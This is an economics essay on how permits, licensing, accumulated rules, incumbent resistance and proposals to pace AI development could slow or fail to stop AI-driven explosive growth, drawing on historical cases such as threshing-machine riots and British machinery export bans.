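Old equipment is mainly an obstacle at the start. If the island's stock of machines grows by 3% a year, machines more than ten years old could make up to 74% of it. At 30% growth they make up at most 7%, so it hardly matters whether anyone replaces them. But when equipment becomes obsolete quickly, the same growth takes more investment. To expand its stock by 30% a year, the island has to build 35 new machines for every 100 it has if 5% wear out each year. If it instead loses 20% each year because new designs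 make them obsolete, it has to build 50, over 40% more.

In reply to Jones, Davidson argued that output could rise a great deal before anyone had to rebuild the physical economy. AI systems as good as the best human experts could provide medical advice, teaching, legal help and therapy to everyone, because copying these systems doesn't require building things like new airports. They could also guide plumbers and factory workers in real time. Davidson points out that some people already consume more than $1 million a year, about 100 times the world average. If everyone reached that level in 18 years, growth would be close to 30% a year.

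The comparison with rich people is the weaker part of this argument. They spend much of their money on large houses, sought-after locations and other people's time, and AI advice cannot supply any of these to eight billion people. Jones also objects that nobody has explained how AI would fix the corruption and insecure property rights that keep many countries poor.

The argument about services is stronger, but services may not sustain rapid growth for long. As expert advice becomes abundant, its price falls, and so does its share of the value of output. Jones calculates that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by only 50%. Davidson assumes that tasks can replace each other more easily and gets a fourfold rise. Jones's gain would sustain growth of 30% a year for about a year and a half, and Davidson's for a little over five years. If firms took ten years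 to adopt the services, growth would average 4% a year on Jones's figure and 15% on Davidson's.

For growth to remain explosive after that, machines would have to do physical work too. In Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, Jones accepts that robots able to match people physically and mentally could bring "really rapid growth". Such robots would still need factories, power and sites to work on, most of which take longer to build than software takes to install.

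## Permits, licences and accumulated rules

A robot factory needs a site, a building and a power supply, and in most rich countries its owner needs permission for each of them. Governments wrote most of these rules to keep rivers clean, buildings upright and unqualified people out of operating theatres, and slower growth is a side effect. (Some laws aim to slow AI itself, which is a different matter.)

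These rules can slow growth in several ways. Officials may take months to approve a project. The law may require a licensed person to do a job or sign off on it. A firm may hold back a product because it would have to pay for any harm the product caused. Zoning and building rules may also limit what anyone can put on a piece of land, even when officials process applications quickly.

### From proposal to working data centre

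An imaginary company wants to open a data centre and completes each step of the project before starting the next. The durations below are round numbers.

| Step | Months now | Months with very capable AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a site and design the building | 6 | 1 | Bargaining with landowners |
| Study traffic, noise, water and wildlife | 6 | 3 | Some surveys have to wait for the right season |
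| Officials check the application | 6 | 1 | A person has to take responsibility for the decision |
| Public notice, hearings and a vote | 6 | 6 | The law fixes the notice period |
| Study the connection to the power grid | 6 | 1 | Other projects are ahead in the queue |
| Build the data centre and its power line | 24 | 24 | Crews, cranes and transformers are scarce |
| Inspect and test | 6 | 4 | Equipment has to run under load |
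| Total | 60 | 40 | |

Cheaper intelligence eliminates most of the desk work here but saves only a third of the time. Capable robots could also shorten the construction, but not the notice period.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation for investment delays, an economy that would otherwise grow at 30% grows at 16.5% if the average delay is 60 months, and at 18.5% if it is 40. The equation overstates the harm because it treats the money as tied up from the first day, while developers spend most of it during construction. Developers can also apply for permits early, but this gets harder as growth speeds up. A firm planning five years ahead needs 16% more capacity than it has now if its market grows by 3% a year, and 3.7 times its current capacity if its market grows by 30% a year.

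Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsnarling the Red Tape* that an agency gets more blame for permitting something that turns out to be harmful than for wrongly delaying a useful project, which gives officials a reason to be slow. Their example is automated track inspection on freight railways, which can improve both safety and efficiency, but regulatory barriers have slowed its spread. Better analysis would help an agency make fewer mistakes of either kind, but officials would still be more likely to lose their jobs over a harmful approval than over a wrongful delay.

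The public vote on American data centres has become much harder to predict. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025, according to *Q1 2026* (2026) by Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these disputes. The number of active opposition groups more than doubled to 833 (Stan, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, 2026). State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in six weeks, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban.

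The disputes continued through the year. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 projects worth $68 billion for the second quarter. For the third, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that developers halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment. New York has started a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, and Cleveland's council has paused new standalone ones. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a wider shift in which governments restrict data centres before anyone has proposed one, to gain time to write rules on land, water and electricity. Connecting a data centre to the grid therefore now depends on politics as well as engineering.

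The totals for the first two quarters overstate how much computing capacity the country has lost, because they mix blocked projects with delayed ones and because a developer who loses in one town may build in the next. Still, AI does little to remove local opposition, since a well-written application won't change the mind of a neighbour who doesn't want the building.

### When a licensed person has to sign

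Davidson expects regulation to stop AI from replacing doctors and lawyers in many places, but argues that AI could do most of the work while a qualified person gives legal approval. The gain depends on how long that approval takes. A doctor who now spends an hour on each patient could treat 20 times as many if checking and signing the AI's work took three minutes, but only four times as many if the law required a 15-minute examination of every patient.

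Benjamin Jones replied that any task left to the doctors becomes the new bottleneck. Both have a point. A twentyfold gain would allow about 11 years of 30% growth in that service, which would matter a great deal, but the number of doctors would then limit it again.

It is also unclear whether a three-minute signature protects the patient, because the doctor might not notice a mistake in that time. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people approved more changes without comment as the volume of AI-written code rose. A doctor who has to pay damages for a missed tumour has to check more carefully, and will probably take longer than three minutes. Liability law may therefore determine how much Davidson's arrangement achieves. Legislators could make the signature quicker by moving the liability to the company that supplies the AI.

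Liability works much like a tax. If an AI system's mistakes do damage equal to 1% of its output, compensation takes about 1% of that output at any scale. Insurers can price this risk once they have a record of losses. If a developer replaces its system every few months, no version builds up a long record, so some firms may be unable to get insurance and decide not to use the system.

Licensing also restricts how many people may do a job. Morris Kleiner, Alan Krueger and Alexandre Mas estimated that it costs American consumers $203 billion a year, according to a reader's comment under Econbrowser's *A Curiously Non-Quantitative Assessment of Deregulation Effects on Economic Growth*. That was about 1% of American output at the time, and some of it goes to licence holders as higher pay. The same restriction would cost far more if AI made every input to the work cheap except the licensed person's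 time.

### Counting every "shall" and "must"

The best-known estimate of the total cost of regulation comes from Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto. In their model, the American economy would have been about 25% larger in 2012 if federal regulation had stayed at its 1980 level. The difference is about $4 trillion, or 0.8 percentage points of growth a year. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours deregulation, commissioned the study.

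In *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) measure regulation using a database called RegData. Software counts restrictive terms such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in each part of the Code of Federal Regulations, and a text classifier estimates the probability that the part concerns a given industry. For example, a part with 500 restrictions and a 60% chance of concerning railways adds 300 to the railways' score. Waste management scores more than ten times as high as couriers.

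In the model, firms' investments produce innovation and regulation distorts those investments, so the losses build up each year. Coffey and colleagues estimated the link between regulation and investment from past data, then ran the model again with regulation counts held at their 1980 level.

Critics have attacked nearly every part of this. The count gives every restriction the same weight, so a rule about hanging up a poster matters as much as one that requires a power station to install scrubbers costing billions. That example comes from *Does Regulation Hurt Innovation?* by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which itself strongly opposes regulation. Menzie Chinn, the economist who writes Econbrowser, noticed that actual output doesn't fall below the model's 90% confidence range for a less regulated economy until 2008, 28 years after the simulation begins. There was a severe recession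 that year, so the gap may reflect a slump that the model cannot explain rather than the effect of regulation.

Goldschlag and Tabarrok used the same database to look for the cause of a long decline in American business formation. New establishments fell from 13.7% of the total in 1980 to 11.7% just before the 2008 recession. If accumulating rules had caused this, business formation should have fallen most in heavily regulated industries, but the decline was about as widespread in lightly regulated ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute objects that RegData is too crude to rule out regulation as a cause, but if so, it is also too crude to support a figure of 25%.

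Some estimates are much higher. John Dawson and John Seater measured regulation by counting pages instead of words. Their result, which the Mercatus Center also cites, implies that American output would have been about $39 trillion higher if regulation had stayed at its 1949 level. That would have made the United States more than three times as rich as it was, and no large country, even with light regulation, has come close to that level. The 25% figure is less extreme, but it still looks like a guess from the high end of the plausible range.

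Even if the estimate is right, it changes the forecast only modestly. An economy that would be 25% larger without the extra rules has a productivity term a fifth lower than it could be. If it grows only by building AI workers, its growth falls from 30% to 24% a year. In the island example, output would become infinite after 50 years instead of 40.

AI could save firms some paperwork. Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang scored nearly 20,000 work tasks by how closely they relate to regulation. They found that the average American firm spends 1.3% to 3.3% of its wage bill on compliance, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation* (2023). Wages are roughly 60% of output, so AI that did all this work for free would save at most about 2% of output. The larger costs are the projects that firms delay, shrink or give up,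 and McLaughlin calls it a myth that the costs of regulation are mainly clerical.

### Why building became less productive

Factories, power stations and data centres depend on the construction industry. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) reports that the industry's output per worker in the United States was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. In manufacturing, output per worker has risen more than ninefold since 1950.

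Part of the decline could be a mistake in the price index. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending on construction by an index of building prices, which has risen 5.5% a year since 1970, compared with 3.4% for prices in general. If the index overstates inflation, real output has fallen less than it seems. Goolsbee and Syverson avoided this problem by counting houses, and found that each worker completed 2.63 single-family homes a year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. Houses have got bigger, but even the floor space completed per worker grew only 0.5% a year, a quarter as fast as productivity in the whole economy. Construction firms also added capital about as fast as firms in other industries, so a lack of machines doesn't explain the weak productivity.

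D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* that land-use regulation is a large part of the answer. The number of homes built per worker rose sharply between 1940 and 1970, then fell sharply as land-use rules multiplied. In their model, these rules keep projects small, which keeps building firms small, and small firms have little reason to invest in better methods. An ordinary barrier to entry would protect existing firms and let them grow, so the small size of building firms points to limits on projects in particular.

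Their data fit this account. The largest 1% of projects supplied 37% of new homes in 1950–51 but only 24% in 2018–19, according to NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity* (2025). Builders with more than 500 employees complete over four times as many homes per employee as the smallest ones. D'Amico and colleagues calculate that being as large as manufacturers would make homebuilders about 60% more productive, if half of this link between size and productivity is causal.

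If construction productivity had grown by 1% a year since 1970, it would now be about 2.7 times its actual level. A 60% gain would close a little less than half of that gap on a log scale. Even that share assumes that regulation is the only thing keeping builders small and that half the link is causal, which nobody has shown. Other countries have the same problem. Goolsbee and Syverson report that construction productivity fell between 1996 and 2019 in 16 of the 29 countries with data. Many of those countries also restrict building, but a failure this common probably has other causes as well.

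Estimates of the cost to the whole economy also differ. Goolsbee and Syverson calculate that American productivity would have grown 0.18 percentage points faster a year if construction productivity had risen by 1% a year. In a 2024 version of their paper, D'Amico and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.75 points by Foerster and others. The estimates probably differ partly because expensive buildings also discourage investment in every industry that uses them.

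Strict housing rules also reduce output by keeping people out of the cities where they would be most productive. In *The Economic Implications of Housing Supply*, Glaeser and Gyourko estimate the loss at 2% of American output or more, though the figure depends heavily on the model. This loss might shrink after automation, since AI workers don't need housing in those cities. The cost of building would matter more. If buildings and power lines make up a fifth of the price of a new AI worker, and rules double what they cost, each AI worker becomes 20% more expensive, and an economy that would have grown by 30% a year grows by 25%.

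### What the rules are for

None of these cost estimates subtracts what people gain from the rules. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Study Brings 'Trickle Down' Illogic to Regulatory 'Costs' Estimates* criticises the 25% figure for this and gives an example from the textile industry. In 1978 the American government limited textile workers' exposure to cotton dust. Cases of brown lung disease fell from about 50,000 in the early 1970s to around 700 in the mid-1980s. Mills had to buy new equipment to comply, and the industry's productivity growth rose from 2.5% to 3.5% a year. The mills might have modernised anyway, but in this case a strict rule coincided with faster growth.

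The Economic Policy Institute's *Anti-regulatory malarkey* cites government figures that put the yearly cost of federal rules in 2008 at only $62–73 billion, with much larger benefits. McLaughlin replies that published rules rarely contain numerical estimates of either costs or benefits, so the official total may be incomplete.

GWP includes the new equipment in the mills but leaves out most of the value of healthy lungs, so abolishing a rule could raise GWP and leave people worse off. A forecaster who cares only about GWP can ignore the benefits it leaves out when calculating how much a rule reduces GWP, but not when guessing whether the rule will stay in force. People also tend to pay more for safety as they get richer, so rules could become stricter during a boom.

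### When applications outgrow the office

Most of the measured costs look like a constant drag on growth. In Trebbi and Zhang's narrower index, for example, compliance accounted for a nearly steady share of labour costs, about 1.48% in 2002 and 1.58% in 2014. A constant drag would delay explosive growth but not prevent it.

But these measurements come from a slowly growing economy, in which a permit office can hire about as fast as its work increases. Suppose an office receives 100 applications this year and decides all of them. If applications then grow by 30% a year and decisions by 3%, in five years the office will receive 371 applications a year and decide 116. Its backlog will be about 630, more than five years' work. The office will then be limiting how many applicants can go ahead each year, as well as delaying them. If every new machine needed a permit of this kind, the growth of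 the island's output would settle at about 4.4% a year.

Real economies have ways around this. Owners can put better chips into a data centre that already has its permits. Software can make routine permit decisions, as it has for some home solar panels in California. One permit can also cover a larger project. If the office approves 3% more projects each year and the average project is 26% larger than the year before, capacity grows by about 30% a year. American housebuilding is a discouraging precedent for this, because land-use rules seem to have made projects smaller. A larger data centre also gives more neighbours a reason to object.

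The most serious risk from ordinary regulation therefore seems to be that it limits how fast people can build, mainly power lines, factories and other physical structures. Rules become a hard bottleneck only where the law requires a human to do the work or fixes a quantity, such as the height of buildings in a district, and nobody amends it. How much this matters for the world depends on whether the activity can move. A developer who cannot build a data centre in New York can serve the same customers from one in another state or country, but a patient in New York still needs a doctor with a licence to practise there.

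## Political resistance and deliberate slowing

A legislature could let AI systems treat patients without a doctor, but doctors would probably fight the change because they stand to lose income and status. Other people might oppose it because they fear the technology is dangerous and want time to find out. Either kind of opposition could slow growth. Paying the people who expect to lose can sometimes end their opposition, but people worried about safety would still want evidence about the risks.

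### Why the losers can win

Suppose a new machine would save 10 million customers $10 a year each and cost 1,000 skilled workers $50,000 a year each. In total, the customers would gain $100 million a year and the workers would lose $50 million. Few customers will campaign over $10, but the workers each have much more at stake, so they may well persuade the government to ban the machine.

In principle, the customers could pay the workers $50 million a year and still keep half the gain, but the workers have good reason to distrust such an offer. They can demand payment now because they can strike. Once the machine does their work, a strike hurts nobody, and a later government can save $50 million a year by ending the payments.

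*Monopoly Rights* (Prescott and Parente, 1997) models an economy in which the people who work with an existing production method in each industry have the sole right to supply it. Earlier studies had found that monopoly reduces output by a few percent at most. In this model, ending these rights could about triple output with the same inputs, because the protected groups keep whole industries on inferior methods.

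*The wealth of nations depends on how open they are* gives Indian cotton mills as an example of political resistance. Strikes stopped the mills from giving each worker more looms, and steep tariffs kept out cheaper foreign cloth. Between 1920 and 1938, productivity in Indian textiles rose only a third as much as in Japan.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* that the prospect of losing income does not fully explain why powerful groups block new technology. A group strong enough to block a technology could instead allow it and tax the proceeds, as long as it kept its power. British landowners accepted industrialisation although it reduced the value of their land. On this view, powerful groups block change when they expect to lose their power, because afterwards they could not make anyone compensate them.

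In the simplest version of their model, a ruler takes a fixed share of output and blocks a technology if

α · p_new < p_old

Here α is the factor by which the technology multiplies output, and the two p's are the ruler's chances of staying in power with and without it. If a technology raises output by 10% and cuts a secure ruler's chance of survival to 90%, the ruler blocks it, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, which is less than 1. A secure ruler blocks a technology that doubles output only if the chance of survival falls below 50%. Citizens are also more likely to overthrow a ruler who withholds a very productive technology, which lowers p_old.

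This suggests that a technology as productive as advanced AI would be hard to resist. But a ruler has more reason to block it if they also have income that doesn't depend on the technology, such as rent from land worked by serfs. Suppose this income is nine times what the ruler gets from taxing output. Doubling output then raises the ruler's total income by only 10%, so a 10% risk of losing power is enough to make blocking worthwhile. A professional body with a comfortable legal monopoly is in a similar position.

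The model also predicts that moderately secure rulers are the most likely to block new technology. Rulers with strong competitors must adopt it to survive, while those with no serious competitors can adopt it without fear of losing power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why the aristocracies of Britain and, after 1850, Germany allowed industry to grow, while those of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted factories and railways. Between 1860 and 1913, manufacturing per person rose from 15% to 85% of Britain's 1900 level in Germany, but only from 8% to 20% in Russia. The Russian elite's fears were justified, since industrialisation brought unrest in the cities and then the revolution of 1905.

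They rightly call these interpretations speculative, because it is easy to judge a ruler secure once you know that the ruler allowed railways. The timing of events gives more direct evidence that foreign threats weaken resistance. Russia's elite changed its mind about industry after losing the Crimean War, and Japan's did so after an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853.

### The threshing-machine riots

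People without political power have resisted too. In the early nineteenth century, English farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing (beating grain loose from its husks). A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer threshers. In the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, labourers rioted more than 3,000 times, burning barns and breaking machines.

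Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to find out which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a machine and 13.6% of those without.

This difference alone doesn't show that the machines caused the riots. For instance, farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and English farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer riots, although they had been no calmer before 1830.

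By this method, each recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger number surely exaggerates the effect of a single machine, because the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in an advertisement for one. The evidence that the machines increased rioting is much stronger than the evidence on the size of the increase.

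The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. This finding matters most for AI because workers replaced in one occupation can move to another, but they would have no such option if AI replaced workers in nearly all occupations within a few years, as the explosive growth models assume.

The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. An earlier working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that the areas with riots adopted new technology and patented inventions more slowly for decades. The published article does not repeat this finding, so I would not put much weight on it. Even if it is right, the slowdown was local and did not stop Britain from industrialising.

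### Thirty percent growth and the people it displaces

Jones applies the same reasoning to explosive growth. Aeroplane owners and pilots would try to block whatever made their machines and skills worthless. Doctors and lawyers would resist AI services, and Jones doubts that governments would dismiss nearly all their employees, who often belong to strong unions. Governments already struggle to deal with displaced workers at ordinary growth rates.

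In the 35 years between training at 25 and retiring at 60, output would rise nearly threefold at 3% annual growth and almost 10,000-fold at 30%. Hardly any skill or piece of equipment could keep its value through the larger change, so nearly everyone would at some point belong to a group that stood to lose from growth.

Faster growth would also make compensation cheaper. If output grows by 30% a year, paying displaced workers their old wages takes up half as large a share of it after about two and a half years. The difficulty is still whether anyone would believe the promise. Workers who kept their votes, or who received shares in the machines before giving up their jobs, would have less to fear than workers who had to rely on a politician's word. (How AI might change who holds power is a separate matter.)

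Jones's argument is convincing about services that a law or a union controls. It is weaker for new products and new firms, which may have no incumbents inside the organisation to object. Jones expects resistance to "meaningfully slow things down", but the argument doesn't establish how long that resistance would last.

### Slowing down to learn

Some people would slow AI even if nobody lost a job. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly a society should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might be dangerous. If years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe.

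Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology has a hidden danger, and that such a danger has a 20% chance of becoming apparent each year. After five years with no sign of danger, the probability that it exists falls to 7.6%, and after ten years to 2.6%. If everyone waits ten years to adopt the technology, they face a 2.6% risk instead of the full 20%, but they lose ten years of benefits.

The best policy in the model is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting in the industries where an accident would do least damage, and then to speed up. If the technology improves faster, slower adoption may be better. This happens when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, because an accident then destroys more as the technology becomes more powerful. Firms that don't pay for all of the damage adopt too early.

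In this model, people learn about the danger just by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add a second way to learn, which is to use the technology more and see what happens. Some side effects appear only at a large scale, and others only after enough time. Using it more is risky because, in their model, nobody can reverse an expansion.

They also assume the firm takes more risk than society would like. Suppose society and the firm each gain 100 from expanding a technology if it is safe. If it is dangerous, society loses 100 but the firm loses only 20. At a 60% chance of danger, society expects to lose 20 and the firm expects to gain 28, so the firm goes ahead. The firm would stop only if the chance of danger was above 83%, while society would want it to stop above 50%.

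Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator who lacks a firm's private information can still do well with an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may expand in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the best pace given public information and changes it as new evidence arrives. The firm may go more slowly without penalty.

The cap works because the firm is bolder than society. If the firm chooses to stay below the cap, it must have seen something worrying, and anything that worries the firm should worry society more. The regulator can therefore trust the firm when it holds back, but not when it wants to move faster. No other policy does better for society in the worst case. If the number of technology levels is finite, the cap is also the only policy this good in the worst case that the regulator would never want to abandon later.

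The result covers only the form of the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set it, who should decide and how to enforce it. They also judge, in hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments was premature, because continued expansion has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. Their model has a single firm, so it leaves out the possibility that a rival abroad speeds up while the firm obeys the limit.

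Whether such a limit prevents explosive growth depends on how long each step takes. On the island described earlier, an office limits how fast the stock of machines can grow. For output to grow by 30% a year, the stock has to double about every 3.4 years. Explosive growth could continue if regulators needed only two years of experience before allowing the next doubling, but if they needed five, growth would settle near 20% a year.

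### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September and set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause, but his plan would have American law require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

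If each generation of models takes six months to build, the wait would slow the sequence by a quarter to a third. The wait becomes more restrictive as development speeds up. If AI cut the building time to one month, the same wait would slow the sequence by two-thirds to three-quarters. There could never be more than about six generations a year, although the rule would not limit how much better each one was.

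On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

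This is close to an adaptive speed limit, and it depends on whether the regulator can measure the technology's level. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic doubts that perplexity is a good enough measure. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that it misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. Regulating by perplexity would also encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

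Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that keep out competitors. Prescott and Parente describe this behaviour, and a large company could probably afford expensive testing more easily than a small one. But the safety concerns could still be valid, and a wait between generations would also restrict the leading companies.

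These proposals mainly concern the development of stronger models and would leave firms free to use existing ones. If existing models were good enough to replace most workers, the economy could keep growing by building more of them, and a limit on development would affect growth mostly by slowing research.

### Could regulation stop explosive growth?

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. They accept that governments could restrict large training runs, forbid AI to work unsupervised in courts or hospitals, or use copyright law to keep companies from training on valuable data. They also grant that the size of modern data centres makes AI easier to regulate than it once seemed, and that a visible disaster could frighten people into action. But to prevent explosive growth, regulation would have to hold for decades in most of the world.

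They doubt this partly because governments are rivals. If better AI brings military advantages, each government will worry that others are ignoring the rules. The rewards are also enormous, since AI might multiply output many times over. Acemoglu and Robinson's history supports the point about rivalry. In their account, Russia and Japan accepted disruptive technology once they feared their neighbours more than their own industrial workers.

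Falling costs are another reason. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months, and that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years. If both trends continued for ten years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost between about $60,000 and $3.5 million. A government trying to prevent such a run would have to monitor a few giant companies at first, and later almost everyone with a room full of computers. The human brain uses very little energy, so the cost of intelligence could in principle fall a long way.

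This is a good argument against trying to keep a capability secret or rare forever, but a much less convincing one about growth. A small group might train a powerful model in a basement, but explosive growth requires an economy to run that model on an enormous scale. A billion AI workers would cost $15 trillion at Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate of $15,000 each. They would need power stations, factories and customers, which nobody can hide. A government might still control who used a model to run a hospital or a mine, even if it could no longer control who trained it.

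### Britain's failed ban on machinery exports

Erdil and Besiroglu cite Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home as a historical precedent. Parliament passed ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against exporting machines and letting skilled workers emigrate, according to Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*. It repealed many of these rules in 1824 and 1825, and the remaining controls on machinery in 1843. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, concludes that the policy had become contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity.

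*The Spread of the Industrial Revolution, 1860-2000* (Clark 2002) includes a table of the first recorded use of British inventions in other countries, with the delay in years.

| Invention | First used in Britain | France | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | 1768 | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| Water frame | 1769 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Watt's steam engine | 1775 | 3 | 16 | 28 |
| Spinning mule | 1779 | 21 | 20 | 10 |
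| Power loom | 1800 | no date | 42 | 11 |

The technology clearly spread despite the ban. But Clark says nobody knows how much the ban slowed it, because we cannot see how quickly these machines would have spread otherwise. A delay of 10 or 20 years would not prevent explosive growth, though it would matter a great deal to anyone forecasting its date.

A smuggled machine was also little use by itself. In 1783 somebody shipped a spinning mule to Philadelphia, where a mechanic who had already built a simpler spinning machine tried to assemble it and failed. Jeremy's study of the Philadelphia region found that early transfers needed someone who understood the machine. India had steam engines by 1800 and spinning mules by 1817, and Britain later sold it machinery freely. Yet Clark's figures show that Indian industrial output per person fell between 1750 and 1913. A country can thus start using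 a technology long before it changes the country's growth.

Copying an AI model takes much less skill than copying a spinning mule, and users can ask the model how to use it. But the chips it runs on are extremely hard to make. Governments have also become better at enforcing export controls. The blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* points out that British smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could even buy insurance, whereas many foreign firms today go out of their way to obey American export rules.

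The largest difference is that Britain meant the ban to stop foreigners from using the machines while its own manufacturers continued to use them. The episode therefore shows how hard it is to keep a useful technology from people who want it, but it offers very little evidence on whether a government can restrict a technology that many of its own citizens fear.

### Technologies that countries did hold back

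Nuclear power is a better test case for that question. Reactors supplied about 17% of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s and supply about 9% now. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. For more than 30 years, the United States started no new reactor that it later completed. The technology worked. High costs were part of the reason for the decline, but safety rules and public opposition raised those costs.

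Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear energy, because AI offers much larger gains. A country can replace reactors with gas or wind, perhaps with somewhat higher electricity prices, but giving up AI might mean forgoing most of its potential income. This is a fair distinction. Nuclear power shows that rich democracies can restrict a working technology for decades, but only when they have tolerable substitutes.

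The comparison with arms control supports their conclusion less than they suggest. Arms control has been imperfect and has not stopped nuclear weapons from spreading, as they say, but only nine countries have such weapons 81 years after the first explosion. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Controls worked as well as they did partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to produce, as advanced chips are today.

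Arms control also differs from limits on AI because a government that gives up nuclear weapons loses no income, and an agreement between rivals can leave all of them safer. Under an agreement to limit AI, each rival would forgo more income as the technology improved, so the temptation to cheat would grow.

Genetically modified crops show that restrictions can also last when other countries don't adopt them. Farmers in the Americas have grown these crops on a large scale since the 1990s, while most European countries have kept their own farmers from planting them. Europe could still benefit from the crops by importing modified soybeans for animal feed, which lowered the economic cost of keeping the restriction.

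### Is one permissive country enough?

Davidson answers Jones on political resistance with the same argument, that one country would be enough for explosive growth. Resistance could delay explosive growth but not prevent it permanently, because other regions would either copy the region that allowed it or become a small part of the world economy.

In the earlier example, the country grew by 40% a year. The table shows what happens if it grows by 30%, again starting from 5% of GWP and with 3% growth elsewhere.

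| Years | The country's output, compared with the start | Its share of GWP | Growth of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1 | 5% | 4% |
| 5 | × 3.7 | 14% | 7% |
| 10 | × 14 | 35% | 12% |
| 15 | × 51 | 63% | 20% |
| 20 | × 190 | 85% | 26% |

World growth takes about 15 years to reach 20%. It then approaches 30% without reaching it, so the world would not meet the definition of explosive growth unless the country grew even faster or other countries' growth sped up too.

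The permissive country's starting size also matters. An economy that produces 5% of GWP is a little larger than Germany's. If the United States, with about a quarter of GWP, were the permissive country, world growth would reach 20% in seven years. A small state with 0.1% would need 32 years, and its output would have to rise more than 4,000-fold. It would run out of land long before that unless it could expand into other countries, which would also have to be permissive.

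Even the larger country in the table needs inputs from abroad. Suppose it imports materials worth 5% of its output. Other countries' exports to it then have to rise 51-fold over 15 years, from about 0.3% of their own output to nearly 9%. They can do this if they want to sell, but their economies are growing by only 3% a year, and they have to open mines and build ports much faster than they build anything else.

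If they expanded these exports too slowly, the effect would depend on whether the country could find substitutes. Under the fixed-exponent formula used for the island's inspectors, an import that accounts for 5% of output would not stop the acceleration even if its supply never grew, but an import with no substitute would stop it. The most advanced chips, for example, depend on lithography machines that only one company makes, in the Netherlands. A few governments that control such supplies could restrain a permissive country without its consent, at least until it learned to make the goods itself.

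The claim that other regions would follow rests on competition. *Resistance to New Technology and Trade Between Areas* (Holmes and Schmitz, 1995) examines competition with a model of two areas. Skilled workers can pay to block a better production method in the first area, but blocking is too expensive in the second. Without trade, the first area may keep the old method indefinitely. With trade, its skilled workers lose their customers to cheaper goods from the second area whether or not they block the new method, so they stop resisting.

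American carmakers, for example, adopted Japanese production methods faster than European carmakers did, which Holmes and Schmitz attribute to Europe's more closed market. They also say the American construction industry resists new techniques because nobody can import a finished building. By the same reasoning, a permissive country could undercut foreign software firms and factories, but would put little pressure on builders, nurses or the police elsewhere. AI would make some services, such as medical advice over the internet, easier to trade, unless a licensing law kept them out.

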